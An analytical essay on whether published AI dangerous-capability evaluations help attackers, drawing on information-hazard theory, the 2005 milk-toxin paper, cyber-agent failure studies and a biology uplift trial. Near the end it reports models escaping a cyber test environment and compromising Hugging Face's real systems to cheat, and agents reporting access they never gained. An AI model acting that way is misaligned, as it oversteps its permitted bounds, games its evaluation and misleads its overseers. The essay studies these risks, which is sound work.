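# Do Published AI Evaluations Help People Misuse AI?

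## Evaluation reports and the argument that they help attackers

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out, or help with, a seriously harmful task, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly before a company releases a model, and companies use the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections. The testers usually then publish some account of their work in an evaluation report, which may be a scientific paper, a blog post or a system card (the document a developer issues with a model). People who work on AI risk disagree about whether these reports also help people who want to misuse AI, and therefore about how much detail to include.

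Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities is a practice only a few years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguished whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it has a tendency to do so. Dangerous capability evaluations address the first question. The few examples in 2023 included tests by the research group ARC Evals of whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread on their own. By 2026, nearly every safety policy published by an AI company set thresholds for computer attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). If a model crosses a threshold, the company promises to add certain protections or to hold the model back. California law now requires developers of the most advanced models to share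 how they manage such risks, and the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties. Many developers therefore still have to decide how much to publish.

### The main forms of evaluation

The simplest form is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a model answers and that a program or an expert grades. Evaluators can give the same questions to each new model and compare scores. The questions need not concern weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a benchmark on fixing failed virology experiments that leaves out pathogens with a history as weapons. In this example, a score below 60 percent, the level of a human novice, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, since real laboratory help is harder than a multiple-choice test. A higher score proves much less and only means that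 more testing is needed.

An agent task gives the model a goal instead of a question. The goal might be to find a weakness in a practice computer system, and the model pursues it over many steps using software tools. The software that supplies the tools, memory and repeated steps is called a scaffold. The choice of scaffold can considerably change the same model's score, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

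Neither form shows what happens when a person uses the model. To find out, evaluators run an uplift study, usually a randomised trial. One group attempts a task with the AI model, another with ordinary resources such as web search, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety testing relies too much on static benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, and should centre on uplift.

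In a red-team exercise, experts play the attacker, changing tactics as the model responds and looking for dangers that a fixed list of questions would miss. A safeguard test examines the protections around a model, such as trained refusals and filters, and often produces a bypass rate, the share of attempts that get past them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, noted in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024) that evaluators run many biological capability tests before they add safeguards. Capability tests and safeguard tests can therefore give very different results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had tested on cyber tasks, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Claude Fable 5, released at the same time, did only about as well on cyber tasks as the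 weaker Opus 4.8, because its filters detected such requests and passed them to Opus 4.8.

A single report often combines several forms. The biology chapter of another Anthropic system card covers written virology tasks, computational biology, an uplift trial, expert red-teaming, and a red-team exercise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

### What a report can contain

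Evaluation reports range from short notices to system cards of well over a hundred pages. OpenAI published a short notice, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, in August 2026, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. OpenAI said it published the notice to be open with the public and the security community. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of Anthropic's November system card, goes through sections on biological threats, cyber, safeguards and influence campaigns, among others.

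Length does not guarantee useful detail. McCaslin and colleagues drew up their standard because many reports left out basic facts about method. Its 28 criteria cover such things as the number of test items, a sample item, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the human scores for comparison. For the argument about misuse, six kinds of content matter:

| Content | Use to an honest reader | Feared use to an attacker |
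|---|---|---|
| The threat studied: who the attacker is and what he attempts | Judging whether the test fits the danger | Learning which route specialists take seriously |
| The tasks, with sample questions | Judging how hard and how relevant the test is | Hazardous facts in a question or answer; material for training another model |
| Passes and failures | Seeing how close a model is to a threshold | Learning which steps to give the model and which to solve some other way |
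| Elicitation methods | Telling a weak model from a weak test | Getting the same performance from a similar model |
| The models compared | Repeating the test; following progress | Choosing a model |
| Bypass rates | Judging whether safeguards work | Choosing which safeguard to attack |

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. Shevlane and colleagues urged caution about sharing elicitation methods, especially those that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) contains a similar warning. Comparisons between models are common and look more innocent, but they could also help attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card. Network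 defenders can use that comparison to judge how fast attacks may improve. Attackers could use it to choose a model, though they would still have to get access to it.

### Information hazards

The general worry predates these tests. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types he listed are relevant to evaluation reports.

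A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon in Bostrom's example. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and proof that someone has built one also helps because it shows that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when people draw attention to a danger that is already known. If a country's public debate focuses on defence against viral attack, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more worth pursuing than explosives.

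Information can pose an attention hazard even when it is already public. Bostrom reasoned that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search through many of them, and anyone who points out the most promising few has done part of the search for him. An evaluation report could create all three hazards. A test question might contain a dangerous fact, a description of a method might give readers a workable idea, and readers might learn from a headline result that a certain model is worth trying for a certain purpose.

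Bostrom's paper, however, only catalogues these harms. He expressly did not try to say how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He also warned that clumsy suppression can convince an adversary that the hidden information is valuable.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to evaluation reports, these worries yield an argument for withholding detail. It has four premises:

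1. The report gives an attacker something he could not readily get elsewhere.
2. What it gives removes an obstacle that matters.
3. Some capable attackers will find the report and use it.
4. The added harm outweighs the good, and a less detailed report would keep most of that good.

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) proposed ways of judging biological research that help make each premise precise. They argue that information carries a high risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available sources already provide. For a report, this addition is its counterfactual uplift, meaning how much better an attacker would do with the report than with only the other sources he could readily find. An uplift study makes the same comparison for a model.

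They compare the obstacles in a harmful project to missing puzzle pieces. Publishing one piece matters less when many others are still missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous to publish. The step that most limits a project's chance of success is its bottleneck. If an attacker's bottleneck is skill at the laboratory bench, learning which model scores best on a written test barely helps him.

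Lewis and colleagues distinguish between facing a few sophisticated attackers and facing many unsophisticated ones. Sophisticated attackers probably know an easily discovered fact already, or will soon work it out, so publishing it does little harm. When there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never discover the same fact on their own. Lewis and colleagues advise choosing the form of disclosure that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage relative to good ones, which may be neither full publication nor silence.

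The conclusion needs all four premises. If an attacker could easily get the same information elsewhere, shortening the report doesn't hinder him. If the information is new but doesn't solve the problem holding him back, he still fails. A report that no capable attacker uses does no harm of this kind, even if its contents are alarming. If the first three premises hold but the detail does more good than harm, withholding it leaves people worse off.

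A simple formula shows how the parts combine:

added harm = N × u × Δp × L

N is the number of groups able to attempt an attack, u is the share of them that use the report, Δp is the rise in each such group's chance of success, and L is the loss from one successful attack. The first two premises concern Δp, and the third concerns N and u. If, to take invented figures, there are ten groups, and one of them uses the report and raises its chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, we should expect 0.005 extra successful attacks. That means 0.5 expected deaths if an attack kills a hundred people, and 5,000 if it kills a million. This is why a small uplift may trouble a biologist more than someone who studies petty fraud. Benefits are calculated the same way. If the report also leads a company to repair a filter, and the repair lowers every group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points,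 it prevents 0.005 expected attacks and so cancels the harm.

The first three premises must also be true of the same attacker. A novice may learn a great deal from a report but be unable to act on any of it, while a state weapons programme could act on it but probably knows it already. The argument is strongest for someone in between, who has skill and money but lacks knowledge that the report provides. Zhang complains that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without such a description, it is hard to say whether a given detail helps anyone.

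### Where the two sides disagree

Defenders of publication are quickest to argue that a report adds nothing new. Scientists made this argument in 2005 when a US health official called their paper a "road map for terrorists". People who favor withholding a report can reply that it creates an attention hazard, because it singles out facts that may already be public and gives them the authority of specialists.

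Disagreement about the obstacles attackers face is largely about which one limits them most, and the answer may differ between fields. Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a state could use perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. They also note that information sometimes substitutes for scarce resources, which weakens the reply that attackers mainly lack money or equipment. Whether attackers use evaluation reports at all is an empirical question, and those who favour openness doubt that they do.

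The fourth premise involves two disputes, one about how much good publication does and one about whether that good depends on publishing the details. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need thorough reports to avoid both too much caution and too little. Secrecy can also hinder protection. Lewis and colleagues recount a 2013 case in which researchers reported a toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. The researchers kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a remedy. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Another drawback is that secrecy can protect the evaluator. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards may become a cover for selective opacity, and proposes that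 a committee with an outside expert decide and document each restriction.

Those who favour withholding can accept much of this and still think a shorter report would keep most of the benefits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) is based on that view and sorts information by who should see it. McCaslin and colleagues accept a version of it too. They would let a developer omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, and the details may still leak.

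The two camps also disagree about what to do while the size of the hazard is unknown. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable, and a good evaluation report provides such information.

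## How much a report adds to what is already public

The first premise of the argument for withholding detail is that a report gives an attacker something new. Whether this is true depends on the report's counterfactual uplift, which is how much the report helps an attacker beyond what is already public. This is easy to confuse with the uplift from the model the report describes, and the two can differ greatly in size.

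### The uplift of a report and the uplift of a model

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how much a model adds with the ratio U = HAI / H. H is how well people do a task with search engines, public documents and ordinary software, and HAI is how well they do it with the model's help. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people could not do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

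A report needs a different baseline, one that includes the model, because attackers can use the model whether or not they have read about it. Suppose novices complete 10 percent of a practice task with web search and 50 percent with a certain model, so that U is 5, and the evaluators publish this result. A novice who was already using the model completes 50 percent of the task before reading the report and perhaps 51 percent afterwards, so for him the report's ratio is 1.02. Another novice, who didn't know the model could help, switches to it because of the report and goes from 10 percent to 50, a ratio of 5. The uplift of a report about a dangerous model therefore depends heavily on how many attackers would have tried that model anyway.

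A ratio can also make a small change look large. A group whose chance of success rises from 0.001 percent to 0.005 percent has a ratio of 5 and is still almost certain to fail. The formula for added harm, N × u × Δp × L, avoids this by using the difference between the two chances. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 groups are planning an attack (N), that a tenth of them use a report (u), and that the report raises each user's chance of success by 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point (Δp). The expected number of extra successes is 20 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.002, or one for every 500 such reports.

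This leaves out people who were not planning an attack until they heard about the report. If M is the number of groups that the report draws in, and p is their chance of success, the formula becomes:

added harm = (N × u × Δp + M × p) × L

A report could contain no usable facts, so that Δp is zero, but have a headline that draws in two new groups, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of extra successes would be 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, ten times the figure for the report that did help its readers. With these numbers, reports with no usable facts would do as much harm on average as the helpful one if every five of them drew in one new group.

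Showing that everything in a report is already public establishes that Δp is small, but the attention hazard, M, needs separate evidence.

### The milk paper of 2005

Scientists and US officials argued over this premise in 2005. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted a paper by Lawrence Wein, a Stanford professor of management science, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, that mathematically modeled what would happen if a terrorist put a toxin into the US milk supply. Shortly before publication, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, asked the journal to hold it back. He called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and, as CBS News reported, complained that it gave too much detail about vulnerable parts of the system that supplies, processes and distributes milk.

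The journal agreed to an indefinite delay, according to the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005). The delay kept very little secret. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons at the University of Maryland, writes in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) that journalists already had advance copies and that Wein had presented the model to officials and public audiences in Washington long before submitting the paper. Wein also described his conclusions in the *New York Times* on 30 May. The journal published the paper on 28 June, four weeks late and "as originally accepted", as McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*.

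Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision in an editorial quoted at length in Reason's *Bioterrorism*. He judged the paper by whether it contained key information that a terrorist would otherwise find difficult to obtain, and concluded that it did not, because all the critical information of use to a terrorist was "immediately accessible on the World Wide Web through a simple Google search". He added that other scientists could improve on the analysis only if they could read it. The department did not change its position, and its spokesman said that if things went wrong, the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

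Simonson and Alberts were partly addressing different issues. Simonson objected to how the paper joined facts into a chain of weak points, while Alberts defended the facts one at a time. Each fact can be on the web even if nothing there shows how they fit together. According to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005), the journal had given the paper the special security review that it and other journals had promised in 2003, but Elisa Harris, an analyst at the University of Maryland, thought the episode showed how badly scientists and journals needed real guidelines.

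Leitenberg and his co-author George Smith considered the paper alarmist and not especially dangerous. "It is not a roadmap," they wrote in introducing a reply that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) posted online after the *New York Times* rejected it. They described the paper as a mathematical model built on a poorly supported assumption about what terrorists can do. Three of its main quantities were each uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, so the true toll might be as little as a billionth of the estimate, which would mean no deaths at all. Wein accepted that changes the dairy industry had made since 2001 might lower his figures, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

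If Leitenberg and Smith were right, the paper was of little use to a terrorist for a different reason than the one Alberts gave. Making the toxin would have been the step most likely to stop an attacker, and he would have learned almost nothing about it from the paper, which assumed he already had the toxin.

Others pointed out that the idea was old. *Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*, an op-ed from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), traced it to a plan that the Irish Republican Army reportedly considered in 1920. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, writing in the Institute of Medicine volume, noted that government scientists had studied the possibility in the 1950s and that the Food and Drug Administration had raised it with the industry in 2002. He still opposed publication, and complained that such debates seem to end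 as soon as somebody says that terrorists already know it all. He was also worried about copycats and disturbed people at home. More than 500 newspapers carried the story, and the idea was presumably new to many of their readers.

### Collecting, confirming and saving time

Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, calls Alberts's defence "familiar, yet spurious". Boyd argues that thinking of an attack is part of the work, and that ordinary facts can become sensitive once combined. In 1964 the US government asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a bomb from open literature, and its experts judged their design workable. Decades later Sean Gorman, a graduate student, used public information to map the fibre-optic network that connects American businesses. Alarmed officials pressed his university, which then allowed only general summaries of the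 work to be published.

These examples show how useful a collection can be, but they involve able people who did the collecting without help. A ready-made collection would only have saved them some labour. It makes more difference to someone who does not know what to look for or cannot tell a good source from a bad one. Lewis and colleagues have this unsophisticated attacker in mind when they warn against publicising even easily discovered facts.

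Some evaluators now act on this point. The industry consortium MLCommons tested how well AI models resist attempts to get past their safeguards (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). It took all its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but it keeps the chosen set private, partly to limit the spread of useful techniques and partly so that developers cannot tune their models to the test. Maple and colleagues ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources that someone would need to exploit it. Releasing a set of attacks could make exploitation materially easier even if each attack passes Alberts's test on its own.

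Information can also be public but known only to specialists. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses a team that had assembled a virus from pieces of manufactured DNA. Anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew that this was possible, but most other people would never have made the connection if news articles about the experiment had not spelled it out. Esvelt thinks that repeating or citing a public hazard does a little harm each time by making it more accessible, and he deliberately omits the references from his own passage on the subject. This worry reasonably applies to evaluation reports, which often cite one another, though the harm from any single citation must be very small.

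Unlike the milk paper, an evaluation report may also show readers which of many public ideas work. Wein and Liu calculated what might happen, while evaluators run tests and record what did happen. Suppose ten ideas for misusing a model are public and only one works. An attacker who tries them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average, while one who has read the results needs only one. That saves him a few minutes if an attempt means typing a request to a chatbot, but it may save him most of a year if each attempt is a laboratory experiment.

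Doubt can also deter people from trying. Boyd cites research on Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police trace stolen cars. Lojack reduced car theft broadly because thieves knew that some cars had it but could not tell which, whereas a visible steering wheel lock just sends the thief to another car. An attacker who doesn't know whether a model will help him, or whether its answers are any good, faces similar uncertainty, and a published test may remove it.

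*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. The researchers accept that manipulators could use their measurements of which platforms work best. They withheld the templates for generating content but published the measurements, chiefly because companies already sell this kind of manipulation. Manipulators can therefore buy the know-how or watch others use it, while defenders need the figures to set priorities. This argument is better than Alberts's because it identifies where an attacker would get the same help, but it is incomplete. A manipulator who can buy a service does not necessarily know how well it works, and would learn this from a careful measurement.

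The last objection is that a report can save people time even if they could have worked out its contents themselves. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the project that built the atomic bomb, after officials had judged that it revealed nothing vital. Boyd quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who considers it perhaps the most important single American source for the Soviet bomb project. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 copies in translation. Gordin does not suggest that Soviet scientists would have failed without the report, but he says "Smyth saved them the trouble" of writing their own guidebook.

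How much saved time helps a group depends on how likely its project is to fail during that time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group has a 1 percent chance of success and a 5 percent risk each month of being arrested, falling out or running out of money. Cutting a month from the project multiplies its chance of success by 1/0.95, raising it to about 1.05 percent, so Δp is about 0.0005. Cutting an afternoon makes almost no difference. A month saved on reading shortens the project only if the group is not also waiting for something else that month, such as equipment.

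### What cheap searching changes

Defenders of publication have a strong reply to the points about collecting and time. The physicists of 1964 had to work through the literature by hand. An AI model with web search can find and summarise dozens of papers in less than an hour, and can explain them to someone who does not know the field. If an attacker can have a model make a collection, a published one saves him about an hour. On this view, Δp for a report shrinks as models improve, because they can provide more of what the report might once have contributed.

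The reply needs qualification even for facts on the web. A model may refuse to compile hazardous information, or its maker may ban the attacker's account, so a report should be compared with what the model will actually do for that attacker. Safeguards matter less to someone who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and its maker cannot withdraw. The public record also contains mistakes. Leitenberg traced a claim that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had produced a toxin through several publications, including leading medical journals, and concluded that the cult had never even obtained the organism. A quick summary of that literature would have repeated the error. A specialist's report that corrects such errors is therefore more useful than the collected sources, both to honest readers and to attackers.

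The reply fails for measurements that nobody has published. Wein and Liu needed to know how well the toxin survives milk processing, and they relied on research into other foods. According to Detlefsen, scientists had measured this in milk itself, once in the 1950s and again more recently. The two studies agreed and pointed to a much smaller danger, but neither was public. Publishing the results would have improved the public debate and probably discouraged an attacker, though a different unpublished figure might have encouraged one.

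Most of what is new in an evaluation report is of this kind. Before the report is published, outsiders do not know which tasks a model passed or how much work it took to get that result, and they cannot find out if the developer has not released the model. Once the model is released, an attacker can run the cheaper tests himself, so the published result saves him only the work of running them. He could not easily repeat an uplift trial with many participants, or months of red-teaming by experts. Much of the background in a typical system card, such as the description of the threat and the general science, would therefore pass Alberts's test, but the results would not automatically pass.

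Search tools are also poor at supplying tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Wein's newspaper article had mentioned a manual circulating on jihadist websites. Leitenberg obtained a copy and thought it was a good manual, compiled from the methods sections of several scientific papers. But he judged it useless to anyone without the equipment and considerable technical skill and experience, and a scientist who had these would not need it. He also recalls that the director of a Polish biodefence laboratory, who had worked with the organism all his life, asked American and British colleagues at a 1997 workshop how they got repeatable results. Aum Shinrikyo had money, good equipment and an extensive scientific library, but still failed.

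A novice who has collected every relevant paper is therefore still a novice, and a report that only repeats those papers will hardly improve his chances. A report would help him more if experts used it to write down what the papers leave out, such as what usually goes wrong in a procedure and how to recognise it. Tacit knowledge of this sort, rather than an experimental result, may be the hardest and so most hazardous piece of the puzzle that Lewis and colleagues describe.

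## Publishing what models fail to do

Evaluators often publish a model's failures as reassurance. If a model cannot finish a dangerous task, readers can conclude that it does not yet give an attacker everything he needs. But an attacker may learn from the same result which part of the work he will have to do himself. This is relevant to the second premise, that a report removes an obstacle that matters, because an attacker who knows his main obstacle can focus his money and effort on it.

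### A project as a chain of steps

A harmful project usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them. Let p₁ be his chance of completing the first step, p₂ his chance of completing the second once he has completed the first, and so on. His chance of completing the project is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack takes five steps, and an attacker working with an AI model has a 90 percent chance of completing each of four steps but only a 10 percent chance of completing the fifth. His chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 6.6 percent. If he hires someone who raises the weak step to 50 percent, his chance of success rises to 33 percent. If he instead spends the money on making one of the strong steps certain, it rises only to 7.3 percent.

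Now suppose the attacker can improve only one step and has no idea which is weak. If he chose at random, he would succeed about 12 percent of the time. A report that identified the weak step would raise this to 33 percent, a gain of about 20 percentage points, without teaching him how to carry out any step. Real attackers usually have some idea which step is weak, so the true gain is probably much smaller.

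Defenders can use the same information. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators identify which bottleneck a model eases and which physical constraints remain. Defenders can then add safeguards where the model has made misuse easier. If models make biological design easier, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders more carefully.

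The calculation leaves out retries. An attacker who can attempt the weak step seven times, with an independent 10 percent chance of success each time, gets through it 52 percent of the time without reading any published report. Retrying helps much less if every attempt fails for the same reason.

### Failure analyses of cyber agents

Several papers from 2026 examine where AI agents fail when they attack practice networks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such an analysis can be useful. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The paper examines the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five AI systems. In 42 percent of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool wrongly. In the other 58 percent, it had what it needed but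 planned badly or lost track of what it had found.

Deng and colleagues then built a new agent to deal with both problems. A basic version running on GPT-5.2 took over two of the five machines in a practice company network. Giving it better tools didn't change that number, but adding a planning component raised it to three, and adding a memory component raised it to four. On 104 short web challenges, where most failures came from poor tooling, better tools alone raised the success rate from 54 to 68 percent. This roughly fits the chain calculation, since better tools didn't help with the longer attack until the agent could also plan and remember. In a separate check, help with planning cut the planning failure rate from 58 to 27 percent and left the tool failure rate unchanged.

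So a list of a model's failures can help someone fix them. But Deng and colleagues are security researchers who identified the failures themselves and then wrote about 8,500 lines of code to address them. An attacker who read only the list would still have to write the code. The researchers also released the finished agent, which would presumably help an attacker far more than the list.

Canada's National Research Council published a more detailed pair of studies on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. For the first, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues built an isolated network resembling a company's. An agent started with a foothold on one machine and had to reach a protected file elsewhere. The task had nine steps in an easier scenario and ten in a harder one. The researchers ran the agents in three ways: with an expert's plan, with a plan the model wrote,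 and with the model also exploring the network itself. The table gives each model's best run with the expert's plan.

| Model | Easier scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 steps | 6 of 10 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | no result given |

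Without the expert's plan, results varied more. In the fully autonomous runs, the best model completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself in the easier scenario and 10 of 20 in the harder one. These results all come from the best runs, so a typical run would go worse.

Mamun and colleagues found three broad kinds of recurring bottleneck: keeping a working presence on the right machine, moving from one user's access to another's, and telling whether a step had succeeded. They also listed each model's main bottleneck and released the full logs so that others could check the results. An attacker could in principle use the list to choose a model, or to decide which part of the work needs a person. He would learn considerably more from the logs than from the three broad kinds of bottleneck.

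In the second study, *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, now testing six models, took the strongest run in each setting and asked a panel of five other AI models what had held it back. They completed 29 panels, and one more stayed incomplete because a provider's safety filter blocked a request. They also compared the computation, time and retries that each model needed for the same step, which can expose a weakness even where the model eventually succeeded.

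When the four main models wrote their own plans, the panels blamed planning for all four models' difficulties in the easier scenario, but mostly blamed faulty execution in the harder one. The judges also often disagreed, with at least four of the five naming the same main cause in only 12 of the 23 complete panels for these models. An attacker could not apply such a diagnosis to a different network with much confidence.

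One run also shows a limit of the chain calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 tasks in its own plan but failed to obtain the privileged access the plan called for. It still reached the protected file by a different route. A step that can be bypassed is not a bottleneck, and defenders who guard only that step will miss the attack.

### The laboratory trial

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could use both the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Measuring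 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Over eight weeks and 39 sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks. Together the tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers chose unrelated, low-risk materials so that the results could not be combined into anything dangerous. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent).

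The trial therefore found no evidence that AI helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Besides this headline result, Hong and colleagues gave success rates for each task and counted how many people reached each of 22 intermediate steps. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. It did best at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. In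 one of the other core tasks, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI asked for their first materials for that task sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A reader can therefore see roughly where novices get stuck. On each of the other two core tasks, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded. But putting these averages straight into the chain formula would underestimate a capable attacker by a factor of about five. For the internet group, the product of the three success rates is about 1.2 percent, while 6.6 percent completed all three tasks, probably because the same few able people did well at everything.

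The trial also left out steps that may be harder. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and they did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. A malicious novice would have to solve these problems too, and nothing in the results shows how. He would most plausibly learn from the paper that he needs an experienced biologist, but he could have guessed that without reading it.

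Still, some of the results were new even to specialists. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Growing cells, however, was easier than the researchers had expected. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the paper and approved its publication. That decision seems reasonable, since the most striking result is discouraging and the details concern ordinary laboratory skills.

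### What attackers could find out for themselves

Defenders of publication can reply that an attacker can learn where he is stuck by trying the attack himself. This reply is strong for computer attacks. The agent that Deng and colleagues built typically needed about three hours and $28.50 per attempt on the practice company network, so an attacker could watch 35 attempts for about $1,000. The reply is weaker for biology, because the novices in the laboratory trial needed up to eight weeks to find out what they could not do, and they worked in a facility that an attacker would first have to find or build.

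There are also limits to what an attacker can learn by trying. He sees the step that stopped him but learns little about the steps after it. In the harder Canadian scenario, no agent following the expert's plan reached the last three of the ten steps, so even the evaluators learned nothing about how the agents would have handled those. Mamun and colleagues also describe runs in which the agent carried on as if it had gained access when every attempt had failed. An inexperienced attacker who relied on the agent's own account might look for the problem in the wrong place, whereas evaluators check each step against evidence.

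Publishing a failure can also put people off. If two groups drop their plans because of a report, M in the formula for added harm (the number of groups drawn in) is −2. A person who reads that about 95 percent of novices with AI failed in a well-equipped laboratory may well give up, but may instead switch to another method or wait for a better model. Detailed results could weaken the deterrent, because someone who sees that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps may think success is close. Neither the Canadian studies nor the laboratory trial measured how would-be attackers react to such findings, so the size of this effect is a guess, as is its direction for detailed reports.

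### How quickly failures go out of date

Any advantage from knowing a model's weaknesses lasts only until a better model appears. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that no model in its tests could complete a cyberattack from start to finish. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

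By May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The February and April tests were different, and AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not measure progress exactly. But in July, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken out of their test environment and compromised the real systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat.

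These changes can be so sudden partly because a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can let a model complete a long task that it was reported to fail. A model with a 0.9 chance of success at each of 32 steps completes the whole task only 3 percent of the time, and would probably fail all of ten attempts. With a 0.96 chance at each step, it completes the task 27 percent of the time.

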